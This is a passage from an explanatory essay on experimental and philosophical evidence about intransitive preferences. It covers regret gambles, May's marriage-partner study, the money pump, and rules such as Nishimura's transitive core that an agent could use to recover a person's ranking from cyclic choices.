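| Birnbaum and Schmidt, Hannover | 103 | Two regret triples | Each choice twice, true-and-error model | 7% and 2% | People, in each triple |
| Baillon and colleagues | 54 | Regret triples fitted to each person | No correction of the share | About 10% | Observed triples, in either direction |
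| Birnbaum, reanalysis of Butler and Pogrebna | 100 | 11 triples of three-prize gambles | Each choice twice, true-and-error model | 11% predicted, 18% opposite | Preference patterns |
| Birnbaum, 30 sessions | 22 | Four of the same triples | Each choice 60 times, true-and-error model | 14%; 7 of 22 | Preference patterns; people with a significant cycle at some point |
| Birnbaum, larger sample | 220 | Four of the same triples | Each choice four times, true-and-error model | About 3% | Preference patterns |
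| Ranyard and colleagues, 2020 analysis | 129 in seven studies | Gambles like Tversky's | Models fitted to choice proportions | About 30% | People who appeared to violate weak stochastic transitivity |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, first data set | 60 | Gambles with one prize | Response times | 19% | Chains in which every preference could be inferred |
| Alós-Ferrer and colleagues, second data set | 30 | Gambles with one prize | Response times | 14% | Chains in which every preference could be inferred |

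## Do cycles appear in choices that involve no gambles?

Nearly all the estimates so far come from choices between gambles, mostly for small sums of money. Gambles suit experimenters, who can vary the prize and the chance of winning exactly. But gambles are also fairly easy to rank, because anyone can multiply the prize by the chance. Jobs, homes and partners differ in qualities that have no common unit, so people might compare them one quality at a time and choose in cycles more often. Tversky's study of college applicants suggested this, but its instructions came close to telling the students which rule to use.

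### Three marriage partners

The best-known experiment of this kind is older than Tversky's. May (1954), in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns*, argued that in many economic situations no utility scale, even an ordinal one, can represent people's preferences even approximately. Part of his evidence came from 62 college students, who chose between hypothetical marriage partners. Moscati (2004), in *Early Experiments in Consumer Demand Theory*, describes the design. The three partners came in a different order on each quality:

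| Partner | Intelligence | Beauty | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| x | Highest | Lowest | Middle |
| y | Middle | Highest | Lowest |
| z | Lowest | Middle | Highest |

The students saw two partners at a time and could not say that they were indifferent. Seventeen of them (27 percent) chose x over y, y over z, and z over x.

May proposed that these students chose whichever partner was better on two of the three qualities. Partner x is more intelligent and richer than y, y is more intelligent and more beautiful than z, and z is more beautiful and richer than x. This is Condorcet's voting paradox with qualities in place of voters. Unlike the adviser whose location changes, a student who counts qualities uses all three criteria in every choice, so she could hold all three preferences at once, which would be a real cycle.

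The qualities don't have to count equally. Suppose a lead in intelligence is worth w₁ points, a lead in beauty w₂ and a lead in wealth w₃. Then the student chooses

- x over y if w₁ + w₃ > w₂,
- y over z if w₁ + w₂ > w₃,
- z over x if w₂ + w₃ > w₁.

All three conditions hold whenever each quality is worth less than half of the points. If intelligence is worth more than half, she ranks the partners by intelligence.

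She could also take some account of how far apart the partners are. She might score each partner 3, 2 or 1 on each quality, so that every partner has a total of 6. If she focuses on the better partner on each quality and gives the other's score half its weight, x gets 3 + 0.5 + 2 = 5.5 points and y gets 1 + 3 + 0.5 = 4.5. The other two comparisons also come out at 5.5 to 4.5, which completes May's cycle. Any weight below one produces the same cycle. Psychologists have used this tendency to focus on the better option to provoke intransitive choices in most participants in a perceptual experiment.

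May counted cycles without measuring error, and Regenwetter and colleagues list his study among those that only count cycles. The number of cycles is no evidence by itself, because 62 students tossing coins would produce 15.5 cycles on average, and May found 17. The direction of the cycles is much more informative, because all 17 ran the way the majority rule predicts. If coin tosses had produced 17 cycles, the chance of all of them running that way would be less than 1 in 100,000.

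Unequal errors are harder to exclude, as they were in the regret experiments. They could explain May's result on their own only if students answered at least one of the questions wrongly about 27 percent of the time. That error rate is plausible for a question about imaginary people with conflicting attractions, and May asked each question only once.

According to Moscati, some economists attributed the cycles to the lack of an option to express indifference. Random answers from indifferent students wouldn't explain why all the cycles ran the same way. But a student who found the three partners equally attractive might have counted the qualities on which each was better, just to have an answer.

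Wang, He and He (2021), in *Transitive mate preferences*, had people choose repeatedly between pairs of potential romantic partners, for short-term and long-term relationships. All four transitive models they tested explained the choices better than the four models that allow cycles, and few individuals showed cycles. The best model was also the most restrictive, strong stochastic transitivity. If a person chooses x over y at least half the time, and y over z at least half the time, weak stochastic transitivity requires her to choose x over z at least half the time. The strong form requires her to choose x over z at least as often as she makes the more frequent of the other two choices. Choice probabilities that meet the strong condition also satisfy weak stochastic transitivity and the triangle inequality, so the dispute between supporters of those two conditions hardly matters here.

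The result makes it unlikely that people usually count qualities when they choose a partner. May's students may still have done so, since he had arranged the qualities of the three partners he offered them so that counting would produce a cycle.

### Evenings out and serious crimes

May thought his result applied to ordinary shopping, because a basket of goods is also a list of quantities that a consumer might rank by conflicting criteria. The economist Andreas Papandreou tested something closer to shopping in a study published in 1957. Moscati reports that 18 students chose between bundles of four admissions to leisure events. For a basketball game and a symphony concert, for example, the bundles were three games and one concert, two of each, and one game and three concerts. Papandreou used ten events, which make 45 pairs, and each pair required three choices to compare its three bundles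 two at a time. The students made all 135 choices in each of six sittings over two and a half weeks.

Papandreou expected people's choices to vary and tested one half of strong stochastic transitivity, the requirement that a student choose x over z at least as often as y over z. Each of his 810 cases paired one student with one set of bundles. He could not reject the requirement in at least 704 cases (87 percent) and could reject it in at most 101.

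He called this overwhelming evidence, but he didn't know the statistical properties of his test, so he had no proper threshold for rejection. The 101 cases need not be cycles either. A student who chooses x over y four times in six, y over z six times and x over z five times breaks the condition, although her majority choices form a ranking. The bundles also made it easy to be transitive. Anyone who would rather watch basketball can choose the bundle with more basketball every time, and with only two qualities, there can't be a majority of qualities against that choice. The study is good evidence that people don't cycle over simple trade-offs between two familiar things, but much weaker evidence about options like May's.

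Also in 1957, the sociologist Arnold Rose tried more directly to separate cycles from carelessness. He asked 74 students which crime was more serious in every pair from a list of 13, and repeated the procedure two months later. Moscati reports 341 intransitive patterns in the first round and 336 in the second. Only three students had none. Thirteen crimes form 286 triples, so the students judged more than 21,000 triples in each round. If each pattern was a cyclic triple, about 1.6 percent of the triples were cyclic, compared with the 25 percent expected if students had chosen by tossing a coin.

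More than 90 percent of the cycles from the first round did not recur in the second, and Rose attributed these to careless answers. The remaining cycles involved crimes that the student had placed close together in an earlier ranking, and Rose thought the student had no real opinion about which was worse. He concluded that true intransitivity is very rare, if it exists at all.

Rose's conclusion holds up fairly well. If the second round's cycles had been spread evenly over all students and triples, only about five would have matched a cycle from the first round, and as many as 34 may have. But cycles are more common where a student can hardly tell the crimes apart, so some should recur by chance, as Rose argued. The study's weakness here is that he asked students to judge how serious crimes were, and a person can judge one crime worse than another without preferring either.

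### Sooner and later payments

Economists usually describe choices between a smaller payment soon and a larger one later with exponential or hyperbolic discounting, which reduces the value of each payment according to its delay. Roelofsma and Read (2000) point out in *Intransitive intertemporal choice* that both methods value each option separately and therefore imply transitive choices. (Hyperbolic discounting can make a person change her mind as a payment draws near, but her preferences at any one moment are still transitive.) People who instead compare the payments attribute by attribute, looking at the differences in money and delay, could choose in cycles.

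Consider three payments:

- A: €100 today
- B: €105 in two weeks
- C: €110 in four weeks

Suppose a person cares most about delay but ignores differences of two weeks or less. The delays for A and B are close enough for her to ignore the difference, as are those for B and C, so she takes the larger payment in each pair, choosing B over A and C over B. The delays for A and C differ by more than two weeks, so she chooses A because it arrives sooner.

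Scholten and Read's *Discounting by Intervals* describes a different source of cycles. Several studies had found that people discount at a higher rate when two payments are close together in time. For example, a person might want 6 percent more for waiting two weeks but only 8 percent more for waiting four. She would want €106 to give up A (€100) for B (€105), so she keeps A. She would want €111.30 to give up B for C, which pays less than that, so she keeps B. But C pays more than the €108 she would want in exchange for A, so she chooses C over A.

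This cycle is the reverse of the one that comes from ignoring short delays. The same three payments can produce either cycle, so an experimenter who reports only that people were intransitive hasn't shown which process was responsible.

Roelofsma and Read found that a majority of the choices in their experiment were intransitive, far more than in the gambling experiments. But this share depends heavily on the number of options. Someone who tosses a coin for each of the six pairs of four options gives transitive answers only 24 times in 64, so a majority of intransitive answers can come from people with no preferences. Regenwetter and colleagues included the experiment in their reanalysis of group data, but each person had answered each question only once, so nobody can estimate error rates from those answers.

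Scholten (2017), in *Thoughts on Analyses of Intransitive Intertemporal Preference*, acknowledges the same limitation in earlier work on the tradeoff model, a theory of intertemporal choice that allows cycles. People in those studies made each choice only once, and the researchers often pooled their answers. Scholten was replying to a Bayesian analysis of individuals who made the same choices repeatedly, which rarely found violations of even the strong form of stochastic transitivity. *Heterogeneity and Parsimony in Intertemporal Choice* also found no systematic violations. The contrast between single and repeated questions looks much like the one for gambles. However, repetition could itself make people more consistent by giving them time to settle on a rule, so errors may not have produced all of the earlier cycles.

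### When the other option is a clue

Even a cycle that survives repetition might have a sensible explanation. In 2015 Johannes Müller-Trede, Shlomi Sher and Craig McKenzie argued that people can learn about unfamiliar attributes by comparing options. If so, a person may have good reason to judge the same option differently depending on what it is compared with.

Imagine a woman who is buying an air purifier and has never heard of the rating printed on the box.

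| Purifier | Rating | Price |
|---|---|---|
| P | 200 | €100 |
| Q | 250 | €130 |
| R | 300 | €160 |

She would pay up to €40 extra for a purifier whose rating is higher by a typical gap. She doesn't know how much ratings vary, so she guesses that whatever gap she sees is typical. When she sees P and Q, she takes their 50-point gap to be typical and pays the extra €30 for Q. She chooses R over Q for the same reason. When she sees only P and R, she takes their 100-point gap to be typical, but R costs €60 more than P, so she chooses P.

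Her choices form a cycle, and each is reasonable given what she knew when she made it, provided that she doesn't carry over what she learned from the other pairs. But she never held all three preferences while having the same information. Once she knows how ratings vary across the market, she can judge all three purifiers on one scale. If she then values every rating point equally and still weighs the rating against the price, she will rank them consistently.

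This explanation applies only to cycles where people are unsure what an attribute is worth, so it does little to explain cycles among sums of money with printed probabilities. May's partners are an intermediate case. Everyone knows what intelligence and wealth are, but a student might well have used the other partner in a pair to judge how much intelligence or wealth a description implied.

### Is it the same option both times?

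Philosophers can remove a cycle more radically by denying that the same option appears in both comparisons. In *Weighing Goods* (1991), John Broome discusses a man called Maurice. Maurice would rather visit Rome than go mountaineering, because mountaineering frightens him. He would rather stay home than visit Rome, because sightseeing bores him. But he would rather go mountaineering than stay home, because staying home when he could have gone mountaineering would be cowardly.

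Maurice can reply that staying at home is two different options. If he turns down Rome he merely has a quiet week, and if he turns down the mountains he is a coward. Once we separate them, he has a ranking:

1. home, having turned down Rome
2. Rome
3. mountaineering
4. home, having turned down mountaineering

But this reply could be made about any cycle. Three options compared in pairs become six once each description includes the rejected option. The three choices then involve three pairs that share no option, so no set of answers can form a cycle. The same is true of any number of options, because each redescribed option appears in only one comparison. In *Normative Decision Theory and Reindividuation of the Outcomes*, Filipović criticizes attempts to rescue the requirements of rationality in this way and credits Broome with the warning that redescribing options can leave those requirements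 empty.

Broome limits redescription by proposing that we treat two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that makes it rational to prefer one to the other. If it is rational for Maurice to prefer a week at home that involves no cowardice to one that does, the two weeks are different outcomes and his preferences don't form a cycle. Otherwise, they are the same outcome and his preferences are intransitive.

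Suppose the buyer of the air purifier learns everything about the ratings and still chooses in a cycle. Under Broome's rule, she can't explain the cycle away by saying that P bought instead of Q is a different option from P bought instead of R. P is the same machine at the same price in both cases, so it counts as one option unless she can point to another difference that matters, such as lasting regret about R. Her original cycle needed no redescription of the options because her beliefs about the ratings had changed.

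Broome's rule conflicts with moderate Humeanism, a view held by some decision theorists, on which any coherent set of preferences is rationally acceptable. To apply the rule, we must already know which preferences are rational, and we can't learn that from coherence. Broome concludes that moderate Humeanism is untenable. *Rational preferences and reindividuation of relevant alternatives in decision theory* (2018) replies that standard decision theory assumes the description of the problem already includes everything relevant to the choice. On this view, we need a theory of when a description is adequate.

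In an experiment, the researcher describes the options. Some of May's students might really have felt that marrying x after turning down someone richer was different from marrying x after turning down someone more beautiful. But the majority rule that May proposed doesn't take such feelings into account. A student who followed it thought of x as the same person in both comparisons. If she held all three preferences at once, describing x as a different option in each comparison would misrepresent her reasons.

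Some philosophers would defend the student without redescribing anything. *Rational Intransitive Preferences* (2022) argues that rationality requires transitivity only in some cases, because utility depends on differences between options in a way that need not be linear, much as in Tversky's additive difference model. If that argument is right, the student may be perfectly reasonable, but no ordinal ranking of x, y and z would agree with all her preferences.

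## Do people keep their cycles when they see them?

An experimenter can show a person the cycle in her choices and ask whether she wants to keep those choices. The cycle is weak evidence that she lacks a ranking if she calls it a mistake and changes one of her choices, but much stronger evidence if she understands it and defends it.

### What Tversky's students said

Tversky interviewed his students after both experiments, and the vast majority said that people are transitive and should be. Those who had chosen between gambles said they had paid no special attention to transitivity but were almost certain that their preferences satisfied it. One student had described the semiorder almost exactly. When Tversky asked whether choosing that way could lead to intransitive choices, the student didn't think so but wasn't sure.

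None of the students who compared college applicants had noticed their cycles either. A few emphatically denied having any and asked to see the record. One of them, when shown his cycles, said he must have made a mistake somewhere. But when Tversky explained the semiorder to him, he called it "a reasonable way to make choices" and said he had probably made some decisions that way. He considered the cycles a mistake but accepted the rule that produces them, so we can't tell from his remarks which he would give up.

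Tversky thought people overlook their cycles because ordinary decisions come one after another. Someone who has chosen y over x and then z over y rarely goes back to compare z with x, which may no longer be available. If she does notice a conflict, she can attribute it to a change of taste.

### Choosing a rule, then revising

Kenneth MacCrimmon studied the decisions of business executives in his 1965 doctoral dissertation. Tversky cites it as evidence that people faced with their own intransitive choices tend to change them to fit transitivity. In the version published in 1968, MacCrimmon gave people problems designed to make them violate principles of rational choice, discussed the violations with them, and let them change their answers. The weakness of this method is that people might change their answers out of embarrassment when an expert on decisions explains the principle they violated.

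Nielsen and Rehbeck (2022), in *When Choices Are Mistakes*, tried to avoid this by letting people endorse principles before they had broken them. They showed 110 participants, mostly Ohio State University undergraduates, a series of rules in which colored circles stood for unspecified gambles. For each rule, participants decided whether to have the rule determine their choice or to choose for themselves. A participant who selected the transitivity rule and then chose A over B and B over C would automatically get A instead of C. Any of these decisions could determine their final payment.

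Participants then made 33 choices, which the experimenters had designed to produce violations. Finally, each person saw every conflict between her choices and the rules she had selected. For each conflict, she could change her choices, drop the rule, do both, or leave everything as it was.

The experimenters also included the opposite of each rule, to check whether people would agree to any rule they were shown. The opposite of transitivity is that someone who prefers A to B and B to C prefers C to A. Only 11 percent selected it, while 83 percent selected transitivity. But 43 percent of those who selected transitivity went on to violate it. The table shows what people did about each conflict.

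| Response to the conflict | Transitivity (41 cases) | Opposite rule (22 cases) |
|---|---|---|
| Changed choices to fit the rule | 66% | 0% |
| Dropped the rule and kept the choices | 5% | 50% |
| Left the conflict in place | 17% | 23% |
| Did both, or changed choices but still broke the rule | 12% | 27% |

People revised their choices to satisfy transitivity in 27 of the 41 cases, and kept their choices and gave up transitivity in only two. Across all six principles in the experiment, they revised their choices in 47 percent of cases and dropped the principle in 13 percent. Bayle, Dubois and Varaine (2026), in *Reconsidering mistakes*, reanalyzed the data and found that people treated violations of only two of the six principles as mistakes. One was transitivity, and the other requires that someone who picks an option from a set of three still picks it when one of the others is removed.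 Their new experiment, with 451 people, focused on that second principle, so the result for transitivity still rests on the original 41 cases.

Some of those cases were probably easy to give up. Nielsen and Rehbeck tested transitivity partly with a price list, in which people compare a gamble with a series of sure amounts. Someone who prefers the gamble to $8 but prefers $7 to the gamble has a cycle if she also prefers $8 to $7, and hardly anyone would defend that cycle.

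Many cycles disappear without any reflection. In a 2010 experiment by Birnbaum and Schmidt, nine of 127 students made a cycle the first time they answered one set of three questions. When they answered the same questions later in the session, with the gambles' positions swapped, seven of the nine didn't repeat the cycle, although nobody had pointed it out. A person whose cycle came from a slip will usually correct it when she looks again, whatever she thinks of transitivity. The high rate of repair is therefore good evidence that the cycles were not firm preferences, but it doesn't show what people with firm cyclic preferences would do on seeing them.

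### Did the experimenters prompt the answer?

People might have repaired their choices because they thought the experimenters wanted them to. The opposite rules provide some evidence against this, because the same experimenters presented them in the same format, yet nobody changed their choices to satisfy the opposite of transitivity. Half the time, people abandoned that opposite rule.

This safeguard worked less well for a harder principle. In an online experiment with 500 people, Nielsen and Rehbeck tested independence, the principle that mixing two gambles with the same third gamble shouldn't change which one a person prefers. People changed their choices to fit independence in 31 percent of conflicts, and to fit its opposite at the same rate. At least some of these people must have been complying with a rule they didn't understand.

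But people don't always give in to an experimenter's argument. In 1974, Slovic and Tversky gave 29 people arguments for and against a principle closely related to independence, and few changed their choices. Those choices were hypothetical, though, and people may find transitivity easier to accept than that principle.

Other economists objected that the absurd opposite rules could have made the standard ones look better by comparison. They also pointed out that only people who had endorsed a rule and then broken it could revise, which left out anyone who had rejected transitivity from the start. Herweg, Hippel and colleagues (2026), in *Axiom Preferences and Choice Mistakes under Risk*, redesigned the experiment to meet these objections. They dropped the opposite rules, called the remaining ones "choice assistants", and let everyone review all their choices. To test transitivity, they used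 two of the regret triples from 1991 with doubled payoffs in euros.

In their main experiment, 68 percent of 237 participants in Bonn initially selected the transitivity assistant, and 28 percent (67 people) made at least one cycle. The published percentages imply the following outcomes for these 67 people:

- 30 still had a cycle at the end and did not want the assistant. Herweg and colleagues call these violations intentional.
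- 11 removed their cycles and wanted the assistant, so their violations count as mistakes.
- 26 did something harder to interpret, such as removing the cycles but declining the assistant.

Of the 41 people in the two clear groups, 73 percent violated transitivity intentionally, which seems to reverse the earlier result. Much of the difference comes from whom the researchers counted. When Herweg and colleagues counted only people who had selected the assistant at the start, as in the American experiment, that share fell to a little under half.

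"Intentional" is also a strong word for what many of these people did. It covers someone who turned down the assistant, made a cycle and then changed nothing, even though she may have turned it down only because she preferred to make her own choices. Across the four principles in the study, about 70 percent of the intentional violations came from people who declined the assistant both at the start and at the end. The other 30 percent or so are more convincingly intentional, because those people had wanted the assistant and gave it up after reviewing their choices.

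Leaving choices alone is also the easiest option. In a version of the American experiment where people paid $1 to decline a rule, they left 33 percent of conflicts unresolved at the first opportunity and 65 percent at the last, which suggests they were getting tired.

Indifference could explain some of the cycles that people kept. Herweg and colleagues showed the gambles to another 112 people without lining up the payoffs, and 45 percent made at least one cycle. Someone who tossed a coin for all six choices would make at least one 44 percent of the time. These people may not have been choosing at random, but the number of cycles isn't evidence against it. A person who doesn't care which gamble she gets has no reason to revise her choices, and neither experiment let people say that the gambles seemed equally good.

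It would be more informative to show cycles to people who have made them repeatedly, such as the student in Birnbaum's experiment who followed a cycle through 192 consecutive choices. If someone like that kept the cycle after seeing it, neither error nor indifference would plausibly explain it.

### The money pump

Many of the students who thought people should be transitive regarded transitivity as a matter of logic. The usual argument for their view is the money pump. Suppose a student prefers a to c, c to e, and e to a among three of Tversky's gambles, and owns a ticket for a. A trader offers her e for a plus 10 cents, then c for e plus 10 cents, then a for c plus 10 cents. If she accepts all three offers, she has her original ticket back and is 30 cents poorer. After five rounds she has paid $1.50 for a ticket worth $1.46 on average.

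The argument needs several premises:

1. She holds all three preferences at once, and they stay the same while she trades.
2. Each preference is strong enough that she would pay some small amount to act on it.
3. She accepts any trade that gives her something she prefers to what she has, without considering later trades.
4. Paying doesn't change her preferences among the gambles.
5. Preferences that lead her to pay for what she already had are irrational.

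Few people in the experiments clearly meet the first premise. The majority choices of Tversky's Subject 1 formed this cycle. But if the student kept choosing in the same proportions, independently each time, the trader would complete a round on only about 36 percent of attempts, even if the student ignored the cost.

The main weakness is the third premise, because a person who foresees the later offers can refuse to trade, as Humphrey pointed out in defense of regret theory. Suppose the student knows all three offers in advance and knows that the trader will leave as soon as she refuses one. If she trades e for c, she will then pay to trade c for a, which she likes less than e. So she pays 10 cents for e and refuses the next offer, which means she pays only once and ends up with a gamble she prefers to the one she started with.

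A more persistent trader can still exploit her. Suppose he makes three visits whatever she does, and each time offers the gamble she prefers to the one she is holding. She will accept on the last visit. On the second visit, accepting will therefore take her two steps further around the cycle, and refusing will take her one. She prefers the gamble two steps on, so she will accept then too. On the first visit, then, accepting will bring her back to a, while refusing will leave her with c. She prefers a to c, so she accepts, and loses 30 cents even though she foresaw everything.

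She can avoid losing money by deciding at the start to refuse every offer and keeping to that decision, but she must then turn down trades that she would prefer to make at the time. So cyclic preferences don't force anyone to lose money, but someone who has them may have to stop acting on one of them to avoid a loss.

Tversky mentions another problem that doesn't involve a trader. Suppose a college prefers applicant A to B, B to C, and C to A, and chooses by comparing two applicants and then comparing the winner with the third. If it starts with A and B, A wins and then loses to C. If it starts with B and C, A gets the place, and if it starts with A and C, B does. The applicant considered last always wins. Foresight helps less here because the college has to choose someone, and nothing about the applicants justifies favoring the one considered last.

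### Can a cycle be reasonable?

Birnbaum and Schmidt count the decision theorist Peter Fishburn (1991) among the minority of theorists who don't consider intransitive preferences irrational. The economist Paul Anand also defended some cycles in 1993. A defender can point out that the money pump is an argument about how to trade, and that a person may have a good reason for each preference in a cycle. May's students, for example, could say that each marriage partner they chose was better than the alternative on two of three qualities. To get a ranking, a student would have to reverse one of her three choices, ignoring a reason she accepted in the other two.

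She could instead decide that the three partners are equally good, which is also a transitive answer and would be natural if the qualities mattered equally. The defense is therefore less persuasive when the options are evenly matched than when she still has a definite preference in every pair after considering all three together.

Tversky had a more practical reason to doubt that his students were irrational. Comparing complicated options takes effort, and people make errors when they try to use all the information. A simpler rule can closely approximate what a person really wants, even if it sometimes produces a cycle. Whether someone should use it depends on how much effort it saves and how serious its mistakes are.

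In Tversky's own gambles, a student who follows the semiorder takes the higher payoff in each neighboring pair, which costs between about 6 and 12 cents of expected value per choice. Between a and e, where the wrong choice would cost about 37 cents, the same rule selects the better gamble. Its mistakes therefore cost little for someone who wants to maximize expected value but can only judge the chances by eye.

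People who rely on such rules assume, as Tversky put it, that the world isn't designed to take advantage of them. He designed his experiments to do that, and sellers can do it too. Tversky imagines a man who plans to buy the simplest version of a car for $2,089. The salesman offers power steering for $78, then a radio for $47, then power brakes for $64, and so on. Each addition seems negligible next to the price of the car, and the man ends up with every accessory for a total of $2,593. He may then realize that he would rather have the simple car than spend $504 on the extras. He could have avoided this by comparing the two cars directly, but the salesman had no reason to suggest it.

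## What does the evidence leave of a person's ordinal ranking?

Someone who chooses on another person's behalf, such as an investment adviser or an AI system, needs an ordering of the options to follow. It isn't enough to know that the person rarely chooses in cycles. When researchers say that she has a ranking, they can mean at least four things:

- A fixed ranking: she has one ranking that stays the same, and she sometimes reports it wrongly.
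- A changing ranking: she follows a transitive ranking whenever she chooses, but not always the same one.
- A considered ranking: she would settle on a ranking if she saw her conflicting choices and thought about them.
- A ranking with exceptions: she ranks most options consistently but has cycles among a few.

### How long does a ranking last?

Many people in the experiments chose as if they had a fixed ranking, for example by always taking the gamble with the better chance of winning. But most of them made all their choices in a short time. In Birnbaum and Bahra's first experiment, which lasted longer, some students completely reversed their rankings from one block to another.

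Studies over longer periods find moderate stability. *An investigation of the convergent validity and test–retest reliability* cites a study by Duersch and colleagues in which 85 percent of people had consistent attitudes to risk after two months, but only 57 percent had consistent attitudes to ambiguity (gambles with unknown chances). *The risk elicitation puzzle revisited* compared four common ways of measuring risk attitudes in 198 people. On average, a person's attitude was stable in fewer than half of the comparisons between methods, and it varied much like random draws from everyone's choices. However, the study described each person's attitude by a single number in a standard utility formula, so someone with a stable ranking that doesn't fit the formula could also appear inconsistent.

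People can change their answers without changing their preferences. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) had ten people compare pairs of AI responses and repeat the comparisons three days later. They chose the same response both times in 68 percent of 75 comparisons. People with fixed preferences who chose wrongly 20 percent of the time would be just as consistent, since .8² + .2² = .68. To separate errors from changes of preference, the experimenter would also have to repeat the questions within each session.

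### Why a changing ranking may be no use to an agent

The mixture test supports a changing ranking, but not a fixed one, because the model attributes all variation in a person's answers to changes of ranking. Nearly all the Illinois students passed the test, but an agent acting for one of them could not necessarily use a single ranking throughout.

The adviser who always picks the nearest of three places shows how badly a single ranking can do. Her rankings leave majority preferences that run in a circle, each with a probability of two thirds. The best that a fixed order can do is to agree with two of these preferences and contradict the other, so it matches her choice

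(2/3 + 2/3 + 1/3) / 3 = 5/9

of the time, barely more often than a coin toss. An agent who knew where she was teaching could be right every time. When rankings change for a reason, it is better to find the reason than to average the choices.

Most people in the Illinois experiment did make majority choices that formed a ranking, which an agent could reasonably follow. But the person may never hold that ranking. Suppose she holds the rankings (B, A, C, D), (A, C, B, D) and (A, B, D, C) equally often. Her majority choices give (A, B, C, D), which isn't one of the three. This is a harmless compromise, because each of her real rankings differs from it by only one swap of adjacent options.

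A more serious problem, as Birnbaum points out, is that many different mixtures of rankings can produce the same proportions of choices between pairs. Someone who ranks three options A, B, C half the time and C, B, A the other half will choose each option half the time in every pair. So will someone who holds all six possible rankings equally often. But the first person never ranks B first, while the second does a third of the time. An agent picking one of the three for this person can't tell from the pairwise choices whether they ever rank B first. Asking the person to choose among all three would help.

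### Reflection and exceptions

Evidence that people repair their cycles supports the claim that they have considered rankings, though many of the Bonn participants who made cycles didn't repair them. Someone who does repair a cycle may also want a ranking without already having one. A person who prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples can repair the cycle by reversing any one of the three preferences, and which one she reverses determines which fruit ends up on top. To show that she has a single considered ranking, an experimenter would have to let her reflect on separate occasions and find that she settles on the same order each time.

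A ranking with exceptions fits several people with repeated cycles well, such as the student in Birnbaum's 30-session experiment who had a cycle in only two of the four triples. Cycles may be less common among other options, because experimenters usually chose options they expected to produce cycles.

### Rankings that forced choices invent

An ordinal scale requires preferences to be complete as well as transitive, and forced choice can't show that they are complete. If a person's forced choices pass a test of transitivity, the researcher has failed to find a cycle but hasn't shown that the person has a ranking.

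Indifference and a missing preference look alike in such data, but a small improvement to one option can distinguish them. Suppose a woman is choosing between careers as a nurse and as a librarian and prefers neither. If she is indifferent, an extra €100 a year for the nursing job should make her prefer it. If she still can't decide, she wasn't indifferent. She prefers nursing with the extra money to nursing without it, but has no preference between either version and being a librarian. No ordinal ranking describes these preferences, even though they contain no cycle. An experimenter who forced her to choose many times might see her pick each career about half the time, as if she were indifferent.

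*Preference Structures* (Nishimura and Ok, 2018) therefore describes a person by two relations. The first contains the rankings she finds obvious or easy, and is transitive but may be incomplete. The second contains her choices from pairs, which are complete but may be intransitive. If she easily ranks x above y and would choose y over z, she must also choose x over z. The same holds if she would choose x over y and easily ranks y above z. Her choices can then form a cycle even though her easy rankings don't, because the cycle may come entirely from pairs in which she had to choose without a clear preference.

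### What can an agent keep when a cycle is real?

Nishimura (2018), in *The transitive core*, proposes a rule for extracting a reliable ranking from intransitive choices. The transitive core ranks x at least as high as y if two conditions hold for every option z:

- If z is at least as good as x, then z is at least as good as y.
- If y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

Here "at least as good" refers to the person's choices between pairs. If there are no ties, the rule keeps her preference for x over y unless it is part of a cycle of three options.

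Suppose a person prefers dates to apples, bananas and cherries, but also prefers apples to bananas, bananas to cherries, and cherries to apples. The core ranks dates above the other three, because no other fruit is as good as dates and dates are better than every fruit the others beat. But it doesn't rank apples above bananas, because cherries are better than apples and worse than bananas. She can therefore use the core to choose dates when they are available, but not to choose among the other three.

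Nishimura proves that the core is the only rule that satisfies six conditions that seem modest. The first two are that the rule never ranks x above y unless the person chooses x over y, and that it keeps every preference that belongs to no cycle. The other four require it to treat all options alike and to give consistent results for smaller and larger sets. The core also contains every easy ranking that Nishimura and Ok's description allows, because their requirement that the two relations fit together is the same as the first two conditions.

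This caution can discard most of a person's preferences. Suppose she ranks the fruits in the order dates, apples, bananas, cherries, except that she prefers cherries to dates. The core drops five of her six preferences and keeps only apples over bananas, even though the preference for cherries over dates looks like the only mistake. It can't drop that preference alone, because the rest would then imply that dates rank above cherries, which she never chose. The share lost shrinks as the number of options grows. With 100 options and the same single reversal between best and worst, the core keeps 96 percent of the comparisons.

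For Tversky's Subject 1, the core doesn't rank any pair of gambles, because the student's majority choices give a preference in all ten pairs and each of these preferences belongs to a cycle of three gambles. Nishimura suggests treating mixed answers to the same question as indifference, but the student chose each gamble at least 3 times out of 20 in every pair, so all five gambles would count as equally good. Neither method uses the fact that the student chose e over a 17 times in 20 but d over a only 11 times.

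The core works much better when the problem is intransitive indifference. In the example of the 1,000 cups of coffee, a drinker might dislike sugar but notice only differences of 100 grains or more. She would prefer the first cup to the 101st, which has 100 grains more, but the second cup would seem no better to her than the 101st. The core therefore ranks the first cup above the second, and similar comparisons let it rank every other pair of neighbouring cups. It recovers a complete ranking that she couldn't have reported herself. For people who follow regret theory, Nishimura shows only that the core respects obvious comparisons, meaning that it ranks one gamble above another if the first pays at least as much in every state and more in some.

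Nishimura justifies the rule by assuming that the person has a complete and transitive true preference and that mistakes distort it. If someone defends her cycle, an agent can still use the rule to list the comparisons that no cycle affects, but it can't claim to be uncovering what she really wants. Cerreia-Vioglio and Ok (2018), in *The Rational Core of Preference Relations*, take a similar approach to gambles, looking for the largest transitive part of a person's preferences that also satisfies independence, the principle about mixing gambles that Nielsen and Rehbeck tested.

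### Using choices from larger sets

In *Beyond Revealed Preference*, Bernheim and Rangel (2008; journal version 2009) avoid assuming a true preference. Under their rule, x is better than y for a person if she never chooses y when x is available. They treat her choices as a guide to what is better for her because the choices are hers, whatever produced them.

They illustrate the rule with someone who chooses a over b, b over c, and c over a, but picks a when all three are available. She never chooses b when she could have a, or c when she could have b, so the rule ranks a above b and b above c. It doesn't rank a against c, because she chooses c from the pair and a from the set of three. The relation isn't transitive, but it contains no cycle, so an agent offering all three can choose a. The transitive core would leave all three unranked.

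Bernheim and Rangel prove that their relation never contains a cycle if we know what the person would choose from every finite set of options. Experiments on transitivity mostly collect choices from pairs. If the person in their example had faced only the three pairs, the rule would have reproduced her cycle. An agent working from such data would have to ask further questions before applying the rule. Butler and Pogrebna came closer to collecting the choices the rule requires, because they also had people rank all three gambles in each triple.

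Choices from larger sets can conflict too. Tversky's college, for example, always admits the applicant it considers last. Bernheim and Rangel would treat the order as a circumstance that doesn't affect which applicant is better. Each applicant is admitted under some order, so their rule ranks none of them above another.

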